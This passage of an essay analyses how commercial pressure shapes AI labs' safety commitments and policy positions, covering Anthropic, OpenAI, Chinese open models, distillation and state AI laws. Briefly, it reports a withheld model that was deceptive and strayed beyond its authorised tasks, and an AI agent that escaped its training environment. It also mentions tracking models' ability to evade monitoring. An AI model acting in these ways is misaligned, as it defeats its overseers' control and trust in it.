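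Version 3.0 replaced the pause with public safety goals, regular reports on risk and narrower promises to delay. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, but only while it kept a significant lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors had contained the catastrophic risks but it had not yet done the same. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The race model predicts the fewest precautions in that situation, and stopping alone would also achieve least there.

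Anthropic says it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. A promise that a company can rewrite so easily is weak protection against commercial pressure. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the February change as a broken commitment and now expect no safety effort that would seriously interfere with business plans.

### OpenAI holds back a model

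OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is evidence for the opposite view. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the model's October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

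OpenAI gave up the launch while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter and competing hard with Anthropic for programmers, which suggests that labs do not always give in to commercial pressure. But the commercial loss was limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI could also have had business reasons for the decision. A coding agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would have annoyed the customers it was trying to attract, and a serious failure could have hurt its plans to raise money. A stricter test of whether a lab would put safety ahead of revenue would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to other people.

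OpenAI had also stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company also had its own reasons for caution in this case, since an escaped agent can damage its developer's systems.

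### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

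*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more specific charge from the Center, that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly, saying that Anthropic calls self-improvement the centre of its plan and claims it will lose to rivals without it. If so, competition is pushing Anthropic towards the kind of research it considers most dangerous. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that self-improving AI is coming anyway and that a careful lab should get there first.

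The statement is an accusation and, on its own, weak evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions. The signatories, who disagree about much else, include safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and a co-founder of the competing lab xAI. They accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who, responding to wider doubts about the company's safety culture, told *Fortune* that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. In such a race, a good reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, so competitors have to improve too. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one. But a lab's reputation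 depends on what outsiders believe about it, and they can't see most of its safety work. The statement did not put investors off at first, since the shares opened 34% above the offer price the next day.

Staff can see more of a lab's safety work than outsiders can. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its offices. A lab that depends on scarce researchers has a commercial reason to keep the cautious ones.

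### Slowing down together

Anthropic says that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs will be left behind. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The problem is real, but it is also a convenient excuse, because every lab can say the same about the others. OpenAI's decisions in September show that a lab can stop for a while on its own. A year-long pause is different, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones.

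To address these incentives, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and require labs to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

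The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, the model's average error in the first stage of training, when it learns from large amounts of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with using loss as the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

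First, a limit on a model's loss would leave out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

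In addition to loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would limit Anthropic's own coding models more tightly than loss alone, so the objection does not look like an attempt to escape a limit. But labs will find it harder to agree on four measures than on one, and they can all carry on until they agree.

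A shared limit on capability would change the incentive directly, because a lab that stopped at the same point as its rivals would lose few customers to them. The limit could raise profits for a time by slowing the growth of training costs. In Amodei's example, a lab becomes profitable when those costs stop multiplying. The limit could later reduce profits, because labs held at the same level would soon sell similar models, and any open-weight developer outside the agreement could catch up. Prices would then fall towards cost, as in Bertrand's model, unless switching costs kept customers from leaving. Each lab would therefore have a growing reason to break the agreement.

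Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had already supported independent auditors and shared standards in September. Without checks, publishing loss figures could even do harm, because better information about rivals tends to increase risk in the race model. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

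### Losses, competition and lock-in

A lab that is losing money but has plenty of cash loses about as much from a delay as a profitable one. Losses matter more when the lab must soon raise money, because investors may not wait for a late model. OpenAI is in that position and still held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic was making an operating loss when it dropped its commitment to pause. By October, after its first operating profit, it was still telling investors that it would not slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz. Google has large profits from search, and the head of its AI lab makes a similar argument. On this limited evidence, competition explains the labs' reluctance to slow down better than losses do.

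The effect of lock-in is harder to predict. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. The table gives invented figures for three labs.

| The lab's customers | Sales lost by waiting | Sales lost after an accident | Expected saving from tests | Net gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can leave at any time | $800 million | $10 billion | $500 million | −$300 million |
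| Would leave only after an accident | $100 million | $10 billion | $500 million | $400 million |
| Would stay even after an accident | $100 million | $1 billion | $50 million | −$50 million |

Moderate lock-in gives a lab a commercial incentive to be cautious, because customers will wait for a late model but will leave over a dangerous one. That incentive disappears when lock-in is very strong, because the lab keeps its customers whatever happens. Such a lab could easily afford safety tests, but it would need a motive other than sales to run them.

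The table also leaves out harm to people who are not customers. If an accident would cause them $50 billion in damage, the tests would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, and waiting would be worthwhile in every row. A lab might never pay for most of that damage. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

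## What the business model does to the labs' aims in policy

A law can make a lab take precautions that its customers would never pay for. It can also change how much the lab can charge, so labs have money at stake in most AI laws. The most a lab can charge is its rival's price, plus the value of the lab's better quality, plus the customer's switching cost. This limit shows roughly which rules would help a closed lab, meaning one that doesn't publish its weights.

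| Rule | Main effect | Closed lab's price ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Removes cheap rivals | Rises |
| Chip export controls and action against copying | Chinese models fall further behind | Rises |
| Safety duties for large developers only | Adds to the lab's own costs | Little change |
| Safety duties for every developer | Adds costs that small rivals can't easily pay | Rises |
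| Public computing power for American open models | Improves cheap rivals | Falls |
| Subsidies for new data centres | Lowers rivals' costs | Falls |

### Limits on Chinese models

Suppose a Chinese open model can do a month of a firm's coding for $4,000, and an American open model can do it for $3,000. A closed lab's model is worth $2,000 more to the firm than the Chinese model and $4,000 more than the American one. A second closed lab offers a model as good as the first lab's for $9,000. Switching to any other model would cost the firm the equivalent of $500 a month.

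| Open models the firm can use | Best alternative | Price ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and American | Chinese model | $6,500 |
| American only | American model | $7,500 |
| None | Second closed lab | $9,500 |
| American only, improved until the closed model is worth just $2,500 more | American model | $6,000 |

A ban on Chinese models raises the ceiling by 15% if there is a decent American substitute and by 46% if there is none. A ban would therefore have been worth more to the labs in July 2026, when the US government was considering one, than after Amazon released Ergo in December. If the government also helps improve the American substitute, the closed lab can be worse off than before the ban.

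The House chairmen's November report combines both kinds of measure. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also include an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The chairmen want the government to buy from American open-weight developers and give them access to federal computing resources, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Under these proposals, most private firms could keep using Chinese models, so the closed labs would gain some protected government work but face stronger American competition everywhere else.

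Reuters adds that the White House is considering a milder step, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. That would discourage firms that worry about their reputation from using them. A full ban might not survive in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, says it could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because anyone can download the models.

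The chairmen also make a security argument. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American lab's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Users can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This is a serious danger, but barring American firms from using the model would do little to reduce it, since criminals would still download the model.

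Dario Amodei makes the same point in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in late July, where he writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and concedes that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

OpenAI's position on Chinese models has shifted. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested banning Chinese equipment and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". It listed the ban among the security requirements for protecting American technology in data centres in friendly countries. Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) interpreted this more broadly, as a request to exclude a Chinese competitor from all friendly countries, and called it protectionism presented in democratic terms. In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against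 openness", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Two days later Nvidia published an open letter with Microsoft, Meta and others, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic did not sign. The letter doesn't mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out, so signing it commits Google and OpenAI to less than it might seem to.

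### Chips and copying

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce similar text. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling them.

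OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported that others distilled their models (America First Policy Institute, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*). In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of large-scale theft from American companies (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). In October Anthropic reported more attempts to extract its models' reasoning. It responded with technical defences, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

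A bill drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through distillation, then consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). According to Zhou, the government had not blacklisted any company for distillation by mid-October.

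Chip export controls affect the same part of the price ceiling, the value of better quality. Amodei argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips, and that distillation lets it partly evade the controls and come "within a few months of the US frontier". Chan's written testimony to Congress supports part of this argument. It describes distillation as one way Chinese labs make up for scarce computing power, along with running their models on less precise numbers, which takes fewer chips.

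A lead of a few months over open models is worth a lot to a closed lab. In Amodei's 2026 example, a model needs four months of sales to earn back its training cost. If it stopped earning money the day an open model caught up, the lab would lose $250 million on it with a three-month lead and make $500 million with a six-month lead. The real effect would be smaller, because a lab keeps some customers after a rival catches up. Export controls can also reduce the labs' costs, because chips that can't go to China stay on the American market. Chip rents fell in November partly for that reason.

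Nvidia replies in its letter that distillation is widely used and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It accepts that unlawful extraction is a problem but wants narrow legal remedies. Critics also think Anthropic is poorly placed to accuse others, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI has a similar difficulty because its terms restrict training on its models' answers, yet it wants a broad right to train on other people's work. In its 2025 comments, it asked the government to protect "the freedom to learn" from copyrighted material.

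One difference between the two cases is that, according to the House report, federal investigations found that the Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which no theory of fair use would excuse. But a rule against fraud would be much narrower than a rule against distillation. The broader rule could also harm developers who did nothing wrong, because investigators may struggle to prove where a model's abilities came from.

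Nvidia has its own interest here because it sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and export controls reduce its sales.

### Who the safety laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other state laws on frontier AI. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement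 in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The effect of a revenue threshold depends on a company's size. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing. A developer just past $500 million would pay 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic, at its October run rate of $81 billion, would pay about a hundredth of 1%. The threshold therefore protects small companies from the largest labs but leaves medium-sized ones at a disadvantage. The threshold doesn't exempt open-weight models as such. Amazon's revenue is far above it, so a large enough successor to Ergo would be covered.

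None of this gives the largest labs much power to raise prices. Publishing a framework costs them little and doesn't remove any cheap rival from the market. The laws might even put them at a slight disadvantage to Chinese developers. OpenAI argued this in 2025, writing that state laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". It proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from state rules on frontier model security.

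According to Axios, Anthropic has supported state laws and also wants a stronger measure, a federal regulator that would screen advanced models before release as the Federal Aviation Administration does aircraft. Screening could affect competition far more than the state laws do. If every developer waits a month for approval, the closed labs keep the same lead over open models. But a careful regulator might hold open models to a higher standard, because nobody can recall their weights after publication or easily monitor their use, and some capable open models might then never be released.

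### Public money and data centres

In 2025, OpenAI also asked for policies to speed up the building of data centres and energy supply, and for the government to adopt frontier AI "at the pace of the private sector".

Cheaper data centres would help OpenAI grow, but wouldn't necessarily let it charge more. If a subsidy reduces the cost of new capacity for everyone, labs competing with each other pass much of the saving on to customers. Anthropic has some reason to be wary of subsidies that go only to new capacity, because its long contracts fix its rent while newcomers would pay less.

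Government customers are more clearly valuable, because public bodies take a long time to approve a supplier and so have high switching costs. The House chairmen's proposal to direct agencies towards American open-weight models would give some of this business to the labs' cheaper rivals. In its letter, Nvidia also asks for public support, including more computing power for start-ups and researchers. This support would reduce the closed labs' pricing power, and start-ups would probably spend part of it on Nvidia's chips.

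### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that serve the company. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily meet. In the argument that followed in August, Sacks predicted that a licensing agency would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

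Open-model developers and the companies that depend on them have more direct reasons to worry. In July, nearly 200 start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Chip controls would keep Chinese developers from training larger models, and action against distillation would keep them from catching up by training on the outputs of stronger ones. Mandatory testing would add a cost that the maker of a free model could hardly recover, since it earns nothing when other companies host its work. Each measure has a respectable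 security argument, but together they would lengthen the closed labs' lead, which determines how much those labs can charge. On this view, a lab's warnings about danger also advertise its product, because people will assume that a model that frightens governments is powerful.

The argument's account of incentives is strong, and it holds even if no one at Anthropic is lying. People tend to believe things that are good for their employer, so people at a company that must stay ahead to survive may come to see every challenger as a security problem.

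The argument that regulation protects large labs from competition is weaker for the laws that have passed. Replying to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws fit that description. Kahn adds that rules can favour large firms somewhat without ending competition. For example, San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

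The critics also have money at stake. Baker and Sacks are investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that signed Nvidia's letter, backs start-ups that would pay more for AI if open models disappeared. Microsoft and Dell sell the computing power that open models run on. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make it wrong about chips.

### Positions that have cost money

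The clearest case of a lab losing business over a policy position is Anthropic, which lost federal business after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. A court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, Nolan reports. A divided appeals panel ruled against Anthropic in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its filing, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

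In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports critics' view that the company's own warnings helped cause the ban. It cites a *Financial Times* count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Axios attributes the ban to a security vulnerability that the White House had flagged and whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. The models were offline for nearly three weeks.

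Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It also said that stricter Western regulation could help competitors elsewhere grow faster, and that new rules on China could reduce the number of customers it is allowed to serve (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). Companies list every imaginable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the losses that have already happened.

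### Lobbying and elections

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google's parent, Alphabet, more than $10 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. The two older companies also lobby on issues such as privacy, children's safety and antitrust, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI policy.

More of the AI industry's political money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes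 overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is tiny compared with its first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion. The gift isn't clear evidence of the company's motives, because the group supports rules that burden Anthropic as well as chip export controls, which help it.

### Telling interest from conviction

A lab that supports a rule it would profit from may be sincere, but its support is poor evidence of sincerity. Taking positions that would reduce its revenue is better evidence, especially if the lab keeps to them once the cost is clear.

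Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon passes this test, because the company could have ended it by accepting the government's terms but went to court instead. The refusal may also have impressed customers and staff, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so it could afford the sacrifice. The three weeks offline in June are weaker evidence, because Anthropic didn't choose them. Its opposition to a ban on Chinese models also goes against its financial interest, but Amodei stated it most plainly when much of the industry was accusing the company of wanting a ban. The test is inconclusive on chip controls, because Anthropic's interest and its stated fears about authoritarian governments both favor them. According to Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, its policy chief, Jack Clark, was already urging Congress to strengthen the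 controls in 2025. Anthropic was much smaller then, but it would still have gained from them.

OpenAI signed Nvidia's letter even though open models limit what it can charge, but it did so only after its absence had become news, and signing required little of it. OpenAI has also asked for relief from state safety laws, which would save it money. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that both OpenAI and Meta used the rise of DeepSeek in 2025 to justify policies they already wanted. This suggests that they were motivated more by self-interest than by a new concern about China.

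Google's signature is harder to interpret because Google sells Gemini, which competes with open models, but also rents out computers that firms use to run open models. It may lose or gain a little from cheap open models, and it waited to sign until other large companies had.

Meta signed at the start, and it had little to lose. It publishes open-weight models of its own, including Muse Glimmer, and earns most of its money from advertising, so cheap AI threatens it much less than it does OpenAI or Anthropic. Its spending on state elections also serves its interests, since state laws could regulate its products. Meta may sincerely believe in open models, but a better test of that than its signature would be whether it kept publishing them if selling access to a closed model became a large part of its business.
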